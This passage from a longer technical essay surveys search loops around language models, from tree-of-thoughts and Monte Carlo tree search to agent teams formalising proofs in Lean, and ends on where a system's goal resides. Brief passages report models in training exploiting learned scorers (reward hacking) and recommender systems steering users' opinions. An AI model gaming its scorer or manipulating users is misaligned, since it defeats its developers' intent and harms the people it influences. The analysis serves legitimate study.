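The paper's abstract compares 74% for tree-of-thoughts with 4% for a single chain, which exaggerates the benefit of the tree. A single chain is one model call, while *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the search at about 70 nodes per game with four calls each. A better control is the best-of-100 figure for chains, which is the share of games that at least one of 100 samples solves. A user could achieve this in practice because code can check the arithmetic.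 Tree-of-thoughts still beat it by 25 points, though at 1.6 times the cost.

An error analysis suggests why. About 60% of the chains had already failed after their first equation, because it was invalid or left numbers that could no longer make 24. Independent sampling still generates the rest of each failed chain, while tree search can drop it after one step.

The team also mixed models to see which role mattered more, and at least on this game, it was proposing. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the search solved 19% of the games. Using GPT-4 just for the rating raised this to 31%, and using it just for the proposing raised it to 64%.

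The crossword results show that backtracking helps and that pruning can discard correct answers. On 20 small puzzles, the search got 60% of the words right and solved four puzzles, while chain-of-thought got 15.6% of the words right and solved 1% of the puzzles, averaged over repeated attempts. The search got only 20% of the words right when it couldn't backtrack. It got 41.5% without pruning, but it reached complete solutions to four puzzles along the way, three of which the full method failed to solve within its limit of 100 steps. GPT-4 had wrongly rated some correct but rare words as impossible, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which it mistook for a misspelling of "agenda".

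The tree added little where the model was already good. On samples of 100 questions, it raised accuracy from 86% to 90% on grade-school maths and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, a set of questions that depend more on knowing facts than on reasoning.

A model can also build on earlier attempts without a tree. In what Sharon calls iterative repair, it writes a complete answer and then revises it, much like the median-function loop that feeds a failed test back into the prompt. The model can see the whole answer, but if the first attempt is fundamentally wrong, revision may never fix it. Results on two tasks fit this pattern. In the Game of 24, revision solved only 27% of the games, even though the scaffold told the model when its answer was wrong. In a creative writing task, where most first drafts are usable, revising a direct answer raised its coherence score, as judged by GPT-4, from 6.19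 to 7.67 out of 10, slightly above the 7.56 for tree-of-thoughts.

### The four stages of Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search uses about the same amount of computation at every level and doesn't revise its ratings, while Monte Carlo tree search distributes computation unevenly and keeps updating its estimates. Programmers developed Monte Carlo tree search for Go, and "Monte Carlo" refers to its use of random sampling. In Go, the levels of the tree alternate between two players. Text problems usually have no opponent, so every level is another step by the same system.

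*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to text, using a single model in several roles. As the agent, the model proposes actions, such as "pick up the orange block". As the world model, it describes the resulting state, which keeps track of the blocks. For a maths problem, an action is a sub-question and the next state includes its answer.

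The search repeats four stages until it has used up its budget:

1. Selection. The controller starts at the root, which is the original problem, and moves down the tree one step at a time. At each state it favours steps that have worked well or that it has seldom tried. It stops at a state with no continuations yet.
2. Expansion. The model proposes several actions from that state and predicts where each one leads. The scaffold adds the results to the tree.
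3. Simulation. The scaffold continues quickly from one of the new states until the problem ends. At each step, Hao and colleagues had the model propose a few actions and took the one with the highest immediate reward, leaving out rewards that were expensive to compute.
4. Back-propagation. The scaffold carries the outcome back up the path, updating the visit count and estimated value of every step on it.

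In the usual version, a step's estimated value $Q$ is the average result of its visits. If four visits average 0.5 and a fifth gives 1.0, $Q$ rises to 0.6. Some systems keep the best result instead. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares more than a dozen systems that differ in such choices and in what they reward.

Hao and colleagues used several rewards. One was the probability the model gave to an action, which they describe as its instinct. Another was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether a reasoning step was correct. For Blocksworld, they combined the action's probability with the number of goal conditions the predicted state met.

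With this search, LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta, solved an average of 64% of Blocksworld problems that need two, four or six steps, beating GPT-4 with chain-of-thought by 33% in relative terms. With chain-of-thought instead of the search, LLaMA-33B failed almost completely. However, the scaffold gave the search help that the plain model lacked, by offering only legal moves and rewarding states that resembled the goal. The result therefore applies to the whole system, and we can't tell from it how much of the improvement comes from the tree.

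### Choosing where to look next

The selection stage has to balance two risks. If the controller always takes the step with the best average, it may never discover that a neglected one is better. If it spreads its visits evenly, it wastes most of them. Hao and colleagues used an older rule called UCT, which adds a bonus to steps with few visits:

$$\text{UCT}(a) = Q(a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n(a)}}$$

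Here $n(a)$ is the number of visits to step $a$, $N$ is the number of visits to the state it starts from, and $w$ sets the size of the bonus. AlphaZero used a different rule, PUCT, which also takes account of the network's first instinct. *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms* (2024) describes it as the current standard for this kind of search:

$$\text{PUCT}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

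$P(a)$ is the prior, the probability the model assigns to the step before any search, and $c$ sets the weight of the bonus. $N$ is the total number of visits to all the steps being compared.

Suppose the controller must choose between two steps, with $c = 1$:

| Step | $Q$ | $P$ | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 × √14 / 11 = 0.07 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.6 × √14 / 5 = 0.45 | 0.95 |

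A has the better average, but the controller explores B because the model favoured it and the search has tried it only four times. But if the next five visits to B each return 0.3, B's average falls to 0.39 and its score to 0.65. A's score is now 0.68, so the next visit goes to A.

The prior matters most for steps the search has not tried. Under UCT, the bonus for an unvisited step is infinite, so the controller must try every step at least once. Under PUCT, a third step with a prior of 0.01 and no visits would have a bonus of only 0.04. If its $Q$ starts at zero, the controller will not try it for a long time. This saves many model calls when most proposals are bad, but it makes the search slow to find a good step with a low prior.

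When the budget runs out, the controller often picks the step with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, since a high average over two or three visits may be luck. With enough visits, the search should in theory settle on the best step. Sharon points out that the proofs of this assume estimates that stabilise with repeated sampling, which may not hold when they come from a language model.

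### One chess model in every role

Chess ratings make it possible to measure what this search adds to a language model. The Google DeepMind team of Schultz and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to fill every role that the search needs. It works on text, and a single call can cover three jobs:

- as a world model, it takes a board and a move and writes out the new board;
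- as a value function, it lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning after each;
- as a policy, it provides the prior, which the scaffold computes from those estimates.

The scaffold applies the PUCT rule, keeps the visit counts and makes the final choice. This division of labour between scaffold and model is relevant to where the system's goal lies.

The training data covered 3.1 billion chess positions and 54.3 billion move values, along with data from three other games. The chess values came from Stockfish, which scores positions in hundredths of a pawn. The team converted these scores into winning chances with a fixed formula that gives a one-pawn advantage about a 59% chance of winning. They then divided the range of chances into 64 bands and trained the model to predict the band for each move.

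The model therefore gives a probability for each band. Using the average across the bands gave an estimated Elo rating of 2923, compared with 2875 for using the most likely band. In a nearly even position, a draw is the most likely result of many moves, but some of them have a better chance of winning, and only the average reflects that.

The external search follows the same stages as before, except that it evaluates each new position with one call to the model instead of playing the game out. It takes the highest of the predicted move values as the value of the position and passes that back up the tree. The prior concentrates on the five highest-valued moves but gives a little probability to every legal move. If the model's output is malformed, the scaffold gives that position a value of minus infinity, so the search avoids it.

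The system chooses its moves without a chess engine, so its search is only as reliable as its own tracking of the board. On positions from chess puzzles, the model almost always updated the board correctly, and it chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. On randomly generated boards unlike any real game, both figures were 99.6%.

Playing strength rose steadily with the number of simulations:

| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo | Average time per search |
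|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3088 | 1.9 minutes |
| 500 | 3131 | 3.1 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 6.3 minutes |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 12.2 minutes |

Each doubling of simulations between 100 and 2,000 added about 50 rating points. The same tournament included a basic tree search with no trained model. It ran 100 simulations per move, playing random moves to the end of the game, and its estimated rating was 805. In this setting, the model alone was far stronger than tree search alone, and the two together were stronger than either.

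Search also helped in Chess960, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions, and in Connect Four and Hex. In Hex, the model had not learned to track the board well enough, so a game engine had to supply the legal moves and new positions.

### Writing the search out in one call

For internal search, the same team trained the model further on a mixture of 60% ordinary game data and 40% written-out search trees. Each tree listed its branches in order, with the best result passed back at each level, assuming both players choose their best moves.

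The prompt sets the tree's breadth (the number of moves to consider at each position) and depth (the number of moves to look ahead). In a test on 5,980 positions, the model wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time. The model played better with larger trees, up to the largest size tested in play, a breadth of four and a depth of two.

A tree of that size has at most 20 positions below the starting one, compared with up to 2,000 for the external search. The whole tree has to fit in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can handle at once, so the team had to leave the largest trees out of the training data. An external scaffold can store its tree in ordinary memory and send the model one position at a time.

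The ratings for the two methods are not directly comparable. In the internal-search experiments, the team stopped each game once either side had an advantage of at least 12 pawns. The training trees had not included the quickest wins, and the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in positions it had already won.

### How far the chess results carry over

The Elo figures should also be treated as rough for reasons besides the blitz time limits. The team ran a tournament of 14,689 chess games among its own systems, Stockfish at various strengths and a few others, then converted the results to a public rating scale with a straight-line fit. Stockfish had two seconds per move, while the largest search had about 12 minutes. The search's rating of 3209 is about level with that of a weakened Stockfish setting, which scored 3191 using a fraction of the time. Stockfish at full strength scored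 3474. The steady rise in rating from 100 to 2,000 simulations is better evidence than any single rating, because it compares versions of the same system under the same conditions.

The model also learned to evaluate positions from another program's search. Stockfish analysed most of the training positions for one second each, and some for 15, so even the "searchless" rating of 2923 depends on a great deal of earlier calculation. Adding a tree on top does improve the results, but few other fields could provide such an evaluator to start from. Legal argument and research planning, for example, have no equivalent of Stockfish that could label billions of half-finished attempts.

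All the tests were on board games in which both players can see everything, and the model can't hold a conversation. The team expects that a larger model could learn both games and ordinary language, since the model has the same architecture as a general language model, but they did not test this.

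## When does the loop help, and which loops are used today?

Without an evaluator as good as Stockfish, an elaborate search can lose to a simple vote that uses the same number of model calls, so the most useful comparisons give every method the same number.

### Equal budgets on MATH

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) compared five methods on 500 MATH problems, with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, as the generator and a process verifier as the evaluator. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) ran a similar comparison on MATH with a larger generator, Qwen2.5-7B. Each paper also introduced its own adaptive method.

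| Method | Qu, Llama 3.2 1B | Krasniqi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30.6% | |
| Best-of-N with a verifier | 42.4% | 73.8% |
| Majority vote | 44.6% | 70.4% |
| Beam search with a process verifier | 51.8% | 76.1% |
| The study's adaptive method | 55.2% | 78.5% |

In Qu's results, a plain vote over 64 samples did slightly better than best-of-64, although only best-of-64 used the verifier. The gap is 11 problems out of 500 and may be chance, but the verifier's scores brought no visible benefit. Qu's best-of-64 was actually a vote weighted by those scores, which does worse than a plain vote if the verifier scores a popular wrong answer too highly. Suppose 30% of samples reach the right answer and 25% reach the same wrong answer. The right answer wins a plain vote. But if the verifier gives the right solutions an average score of 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.65, the wrong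 answer wins the weighted vote by 0.163 to 0.150.

With Qwen2.5-7B and a different verifier, best-of-N scored 3.4 points higher than the vote, so neither method is consistently better than the other. Beam search beat both in each study.

Qu's adaptive method also works step by step, but it chooses which steps to check. Ordinary code first rejects malformed steps, such as ones that use an undefined symbol. A learned score that takes little compute then ranks the rest, and the scaffold sends only the top few to the verifier, with more checks where the choice looks uncertain. The method used 44.8 verifier calls per problem on average, against a budget of 64 for the others. That is 30% fewer, not the 44% given in the abstract. When Qu dropped the filtering and ranking and had the verifier check every proposed step, accuracy fell to 45.0%, about the same as the plain vote.

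Two methods that make the same number of verifier calls can still use different amounts of computation. Best-of-64 writes 64 complete solutions, while a call in a tree search may check a single step.

### Which problems repay more computation

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) argued that the best loop depends on how hard the problem is for the model. They took 2,048 samples per MATH problem from a version of Google's PaLM 2 and sorted the problems into five groups by success rate. For each group, they chose the method that worked best on half the problems and tested it on the other half.

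On easier problems, having the model revise its answer several times was often the better use of computation, since the first attempt was usually on the right track. Harder problems may need a completely different approach, which favours independent samples or a tree search. The team could match or beat best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation by choosing the method according to difficulty. But that figure leaves out the computation needed to estimate difficulty, and the 2,048 samples used for the estimate are 32 times the budget of Qu's baselines.

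Snell and colleagues also tested whether a developer would do better to train a larger model. By a common approximation, training a model with $P$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6PD$ operations, and generating $G$ tokens over its working life takes about $2PG$. A model 14 times larger multiplies both costs by 14. If the small model receives the same total, it can generate $k$ times as many tokens, where

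$$14\,(6PD + 2PG) = 6PD + 2PkG, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 14 + 39\,\frac{D}{G}$$

If the model will generate a tenth as many tokens as it trained on, $k$ is about 400, which allows a lot of search on every question. If it will generate ten times as many, $k$ is only about 18.

In one such comparison, a small model with extra computation at inference often beat a model about 14 times larger that answered once. The small model kept its advantage on easy problems even under heavy use, but the larger model did better on harder ones as use grew. Extra computation helped very little on the hardest problems, which is consistent with the coverage formula.

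Later results mostly fit this pattern. Krasniqi and colleagues found that, with 32 candidates per problem, beam search scored 63.1% on hard problems, compared with 55.4% for best-of-N, but 87.4% on easy ones, compared with 89.7%. They write that step-level checking wins on both at this budget, but their figures for easy problems contradict this. Qu's method also performed worst on the hardest fifth of MATH, where the generator often failed to propose a correct step.

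Allocation can also be applied to the checking itself. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget among candidate answers and among separate criteria, such as numerical consistency and valid logic. Failing one criterion rules out an answer, while accepting it requires evidence on every criterion. It therefore makes sense to start with checks that need little compute and save more demanding ones for answers that still look plausible.

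### How accurate the evaluator must be

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how good an evaluator has to be before tree search is worthwhile. CodeLlama-13B, an open model from Meta, wrote database queries, as well as short programs to solve GSM8K problems. The team first used artificial evaluators, which they call discriminators, of known accuracy. Code with access to the right answer computed each candidate's true score, then inverted it in a chosen fraction of cases.

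"When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning? It Depends on the Discriminator" compares tree search with re-ranking (best-of-N) and repeated revision. Re-ranking improved steadily as the discriminator, which scores the candidates, became more accurate. Tree search did worse than both other methods when accuracy was 80% or lower, but improved sharply at 90% and began to overtake them. Revision was generally no better than re-ranking until the discriminator was perfect. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than either.

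How this tree search scored steps helps explain the threshold. The scaffold completed each unfinished program several times and gave the step the highest score among the completions. If a step is a dead end and all five of its completions are wrong, a discriminator with 80% accuracy will give at least one of them a high score with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. At 90% accuracy the probability is 41%, and at 95% it is 23%. The search runs this risk at every step, while re-ranking scores each finished program only once.

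The language models of the time were mostly not accurate enough. Given one right and one wrong program, GPT-4-Turbo scored the right one higher about 76% of the time on the two database benchmarks and 93.8% of the time on GSM8K. CodeLlama-13B did so 49% to 62% of the time. Feedback from the environment made discriminators more accurate, by up to 30.2 points on database queries and 8.4 on maths, but tree search still did barely better than re-ranking.

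The 90% threshold is specific to that setup. A search that averages its scores instead of taking the highest would suffer less from a single mistake. The beam searches in the 2026 studies did improve results with learned verifiers. Several of the most ambitious recent systems avoid the problem by using an evaluator that is almost always right, such as a proof checker.

### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts

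In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1*, lists process verifiers and Monte Carlo tree search among the methods the team tried without success.

The team gave three reasons for abandoning process verifiers. First, a single step in general reasoning is hard to define. Second, an intermediate step is hard to check, because labels from models were not good enough and labels from people are too slow to collect at scale. Third, a model in training learns to exploit a learned scorer, so the developers must keep retraining the scorer.

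For tree search, the team had the model divide its answers into parts, used a trained value model to guide a search over those parts, and trained both models on the results. Text can continue in so many ways that the team capped the number of continuations from each state, which could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model also guided every step, and the team found it difficult to train a good one.

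These were failures to improve a model through training. According to the same report, process verifiers are good at re-ranking finished answers, and tree search can improve answers at inference when a trained value model guides it. The report is therefore weak evidence against putting a search loop around a model that is already trained.

In the same month, *rStar-Math*, by Guan, Zhang and colleagues, showed that the training recipe could succeed in a narrower setting. They trained small models on the results of tree search over maths problems. They wrote each step partly as Python code, so that running the code could eliminate many bad steps, and trained the evaluator to rank steps instead of scoring each one exactly. The system raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 58.8% to 90.0%.

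DeepSeek returned to learned evaluators in November 2025 with *DeepSeekMath-V2*, this time using one to judge whole proofs written in ordinary language. The generator revised its best proofs in response to the evaluator's criticisms. Using a large amount of compute at inference time, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously hard university mathematics competition.

### Loops in use in 2025 and 2026

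Several well-documented systems put the generator, evaluator and controller in quite different places:

| Loop | Generator | Evaluator | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini models that rewrite programs | Code that runs and scores each program | A program database that chooses what to build on |
| High-compute runs of Claude 4 | Parallel attempts at a software fix | Existing tests, then a learned scoring model | Code that filters the attempts and returns the best |
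| Anthropic's November 2026 proof team | 1,000 agents | The proof checker Lean, and a grader | A lead agent, with a shared database |
| Axiom's group theory project | Dozens of agents | Lean | Axiom's staff, working from a blueprint |

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that Georgiev and colleagues applied to 67 mathematical problems, comes closest to a classical search. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, first described the system. In each round, the scaffold draws earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A fast Gemini model supplies many suggestions, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones. The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps a variety of weaker ones, because a search that only improves its current best program can get stuck. The system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers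 with 48 multiplications, where the standard method from 1969 needs 49.

Novikov and colleagues also tested how much the loop contributed. In one version, the scaffold gave the models the same starting program every time, so they could not build on earlier successes. Results were clearly worse on both tasks. Results were also worse when the scaffold used only a small model, so the search could not make up for a weak generator.

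Companies have used a simpler loop, parallel sampling, for the most expensive settings of their models, but they seldom explain fully how it works. When Google released its Deep Think setting in 2025, it described a system that generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them. OpenAI said that GPT-5 pro uses parallel computation at inference. Neither company explained in its announcement how the system reaches its final answer.

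Anthropic's May 2025 benchmark results for Claude 4 included scores from a scaffold that sampled several fixes for each software issue, discarded any that broke the project's visible tests, and had a scoring model choose among the rest. The scaffold raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench, from 72.7% to 80.2%. This gain is more realistic than the earlier coverage figures because the scaffold could not use the hidden grading tests to choose a fix.

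### Agent teams and a proof checker

An agent here is a language model running in its own loop, with tools that let it write files, run programs and read the results. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how such agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in September 2026. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. The mathematics was already known, and the agents were searching for a version of it that Lean would accept. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by a mathematician who had been formalising a more modern proof, says they followed a 1995 account of the original argument.

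Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the solution, a platform of the same name that lets agents reuse one another's checked results. The platform keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it, and any agent can look up which unproved pieces are ready for work. In this project, ordinary code and a human researcher did much of the controller's job.

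Two months later, a team at Anthropic removed both. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, with about a third as many output tokens and a seventh as much code. The prompt appointed a lead agent to divide the work among 999 helpers. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in a general-purpose database and submitted their proofs to a shared repository. Lean and a grader checked the proofs. The scaffold itself did little to direct the work beyond sending the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, with encouragement to keep going.

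These figures don't show how much faster a larger team is, because the second run also used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved. It had 60 statements left to prove, 59 of them intermediate milestones. The larger number of agents does account for part of the speed, since the run took 28,700 agent-hours, more than dozens of agents could accumulate in 11 days. The run is better evidence that a model can take over most of the controller's work, at least when an exact checker rejects its mistakes.

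People kept more control in an even larger project. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. The agents began with a blueprint of 108 milestones that drew on 139 papers and books. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published the blueprint alongside the code in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

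The project had to depart from the published literature in 34 notable places. The most substantial departure was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a published argument was flawed and the project took another route. Retrying the same step would not have helped, because the plan itself was wrong.

*Maestro* (Zhou, 2026) applies that lesson in a scaffold. Earlier proof systems split a hard statement into lemmas, then split again any lemma they could not prove. But a proof attempt may fail because the prover needs a hint, the lemma is false, or the plan it belongs to is flawed, and further splitting can waste the rest of the budget. In Maestro, the agents report why they failed, and a coordinator that sees the whole proof can offer guidance, correct the lemma or discard that branch of the plan.

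### Models that already reason at length

A reasoning model already does some searching within a single call, so an outer loop must offer something more, such as speed. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using the reasoning model s1.1-32B on the 500 MATH problems. For a given number of tokens, one longer chain of reasoning was more accurate than a vote over several shorter ones. But separate chains can run in parallel, while a model must write the tokens of one chain in order, so the vote reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

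On harder tasks, a loop can help the system solve more problems. Zhou compared Maestro with Claude Code, using Claude Opus 5 in both. Claude Code already lets the model run programs and try again, so the comparison tested the effect of adding a further loop. Maestro proved 34 of 48 recent research-level theorems, and Claude Code proved 19. Across four models, Maestro did better on every benchmark that the simpler agent had not already nearly solved. A coordinated team may also use more computation than one agent, so the 15 extra theorems reflect the whole scaffold and not just coordination.

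In *AIProver*, Ganesh (2026) reports gains on the related task of translating research mathematics into Lean without changing its meaning. Adding AIProver raised the share of correct translations from 41.9% to 79.8% for Claude Code and from 34.1% to 62.4% for OpenAI's Codex. AIProver includes a specially trained model, so its scaffold does not account for the whole gain. The scaffold is itself a search loop, and it was designed by an evolutionary search that used the verifiers' reports on what had gone wrong.

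External search still helps strong reasoning models, but the best evidence comes from long tasks with a reliable outside check. There is less reason to expect much from a hand-built tree with learned scores for each step, because its clearest successes on text involve small or older models, and newer models do more of that exploring in their own reasoning. The 1,000-agent run is consistent with this. Its agents worked without the specialised platform and the researcher's direction, but they still relied on Lean to reject bad proofs and on a shared record of what the team had finished.

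## Does the goal sit in the model, the scaffold or the whole system?

When 1,000 agents work for a day on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, most people would say that something is trying to prove the theorem, but it is harder to say what. The model produces text, the prompt states the task, Lean rejects bad proofs, and the scaffold sends reminders to keep going. Whether the goal belongs to one of these parts or to the whole system depends partly on what it takes to have a goal.

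### Accounts of goal-directedness

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what an object will do, one of which involves attributing goals to it. The first is to apply physics to its parts. The second, the design stance, is to assume that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, someone playing against a chess computer will expect it not to take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett argues that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and across many cases, the system really does have beliefs.

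This standard is easy to meet, and Dennett accepts that even thermostats meet it. The median-function loop described at the start would too, since an observer can predict that it will return a function that passes the tests. But anyone who can read a dozen lines of code can make the same prediction from the design stance. The intentional stance is more useful when the design is too complicated to follow, as with the 1,000 agents.

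*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test, defining agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse learns this and changes direction, that is evidence that it was going right because of the cheese.

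A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most reinforcement learning systems, where the training process adapts but the finished network, with its weights frozen, generally doesn't. A language model is a less clear case. Its weights are also frozen, but a prompt can tell it that its actions now have different effects, and it may then choose differently.

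MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice among $k$ options, the measure is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,\,s]}$$

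MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. $U$ is the supposed goal, written as a utility function, $s$ is what the system observes, $d$ is its choice, and $\pi$ is its actual behaviour. The model behaviour $\pi_\beta$ favours options with higher expected utility, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. Because the formula uses the best-fitting $\beta$, a system that pursues the goal clumsily still gets some credit.

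Suppose a mouse can see which of two sides the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model gives its choices an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and random guessing gives −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always avoids it also scores 0.69, because the measure doesn't depend on the direction of the preference. A mouse that moves at random scores zero.

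The same calculation works for a search loop. Suppose a model answers four-option questions by guessing at random, so its score for being directed at right answers is zero. A scaffold draws eight guesses per question and returns one that an exact checker accepts, or any of them if all eight fail. The loop gives the right answer with probability $1-0.75^8$, or about 0.90, and scores 0.95 out of a possible 1.39. By this measure, the loop is strongly directed at right answers, even though the model inside it is not.

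### Swapping one part at a time

Kenton's test suggests a simple way to find out where a loop's target comes from. A researcher can change only the evaluator, then only the model, and check each time whether the system starts to pursue a different target.

| Loop | Same model, new evaluator | Same evaluator, new model | Where the target comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | A rule that picks the rarest answer returns oddities | The loop returns whatever the new model gives most often | The model's base distribution, since the vote adds only agreement |
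| Best-of-N with a test suite | The loop selects programs that pass the new tests | The target stays the same, with more or less success | The test suite |
| Tree-of-thoughts on the Game of 24 | If the rating prompt and final check use 25, the search looks for 25 | The target stays the same, with more or less success | The rating prompt and the final check |
| AlphaEvolve | The system works on a different mathematical problem | The target stays the same, with more or less success | The user's scoring code |
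| Tree search with the chess model | No separate swap, because the model is the evaluator | The system plays for whatever the new model values | The model's values and the controller's rule together |

Most of these swaps are thought experiments, but researchers have come close to running some of them. The AlphaEvolve team used the same system on 67 problems, changing the problem description and scoring code for each. In the tree-of-thoughts experiments, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 in either role changed how many games the search solved, but every version still searched for ways to make 24.

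Self-consistency is the weakest case of goal-directedness in the table. Nothing in its loop depends on which answer is correct, so changing the correct answer would not change the outcome.

A loop with a test suite does respond to the target, but it can only select from what the model generates. If a programmer replaced the median tests with tests for the largest number and left the prompt alone, the model would keep writing median functions and almost none would pass. Most loops therefore include the goal twice, in the prompt to guide the model and in the evaluator to select among its outputs, so a developer who changes one must also change the other.

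Some agents have no separate evaluator, so the goal appears only in the prompt. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a scaffold whose controller resumes the conversation with a reminder of the goal and suggests rereading the description of the environment if necessary, but gives no task-specific advice. Changes in guidance and control can improve performance even when the model stays the same, so the scaffold may help the agent persist even if it adds no knowledge. But the paper also describes an earlier comparison in which a more capable model or more reasoning effort often made a bigger difference than the choice between scaffold variants.

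In the chess system, the goal is split between the model and the controller. The model estimates the chance of winning after each move, which is not in itself an attempt to win. The controller looks for moves with high estimates, but its code doesn't specify what the estimates mean. The system would play to lose if we changed only the model, by reversing its estimates, or only the controller, by making it look for low estimates.

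Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar division in a common type of reinforcement learning. One component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, takes the action that the critic rates highest. At a fine level of detail, their method finds two agents, an actor that pursues high ratings and a critic that pursues accurate ones. Someone who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence the reward. A coarser description that treats the pair as one agent avoids this error. Safety reviewers who examine each part of a search loop separately could make the same mistake.

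### Scoring a text and changing the world

A proof checker gives a proof the same verdict whether someone later publishes or deletes it. A loop that uses one will select valid proofs, but it won't favour proofs that people are likely to read, cite or pay for. If publishing a certain kind of proof began to cause harm, the loop would still return the same proofs. It therefore passes Kenton's test for the checker's verdict and fails it for anything that happens afterwards.

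Optimising effects requires a score that depends on what an output does. The evaluator can measure this, for example by showing several advertisements to real customers and counting the sales, or predict it with a model of how customers behave. The output must also be able to affect the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has zero goal-directedness towards anything its decisions cannot affect, so a loop that writes advertisements nobody sees is not directed at sales, however persuasive the advertisements are.

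To pursue an effect over a longer period, a system also has to observe what its last action did and choose again. Its score has to cover the whole sequence of actions, so that a step can get credit for what it makes possible later. A coding agent already has some of this, since it can respond to the results of the programs it runs. If it works in a sealed test environment, its effects stay there, but much the same scaffold connected to a company's servers will affect the company.

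It isn't always obvious which kind of score a system has. One worry is that recommendation systems may push users towards more extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. A proposed remedy was to optimise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks. The system would then gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that whether this works depends on where the predictions come from. If developers fit the user model to past clicks, as they commonly do, its predictions already reflect how recommendations change people. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system may then be influencing its users in a goal-directed way, even though it optimises only predicted clicks.

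This limits what an auditor can learn from a loop's output alone. Another of MacDermott's theorems implies that a system that acts on the world only through its text will always score at least as high towards the text as towards any effect of the text. But the score for the text means little, because a program that always prints "hello" is maximally directed at printing "hello", and any deterministic language model is maximally directed at producing its own output. Auditors who want to know whether a loop is pursuing sales, votes or continued attention have to measure those things too.

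### The case for the scaffold

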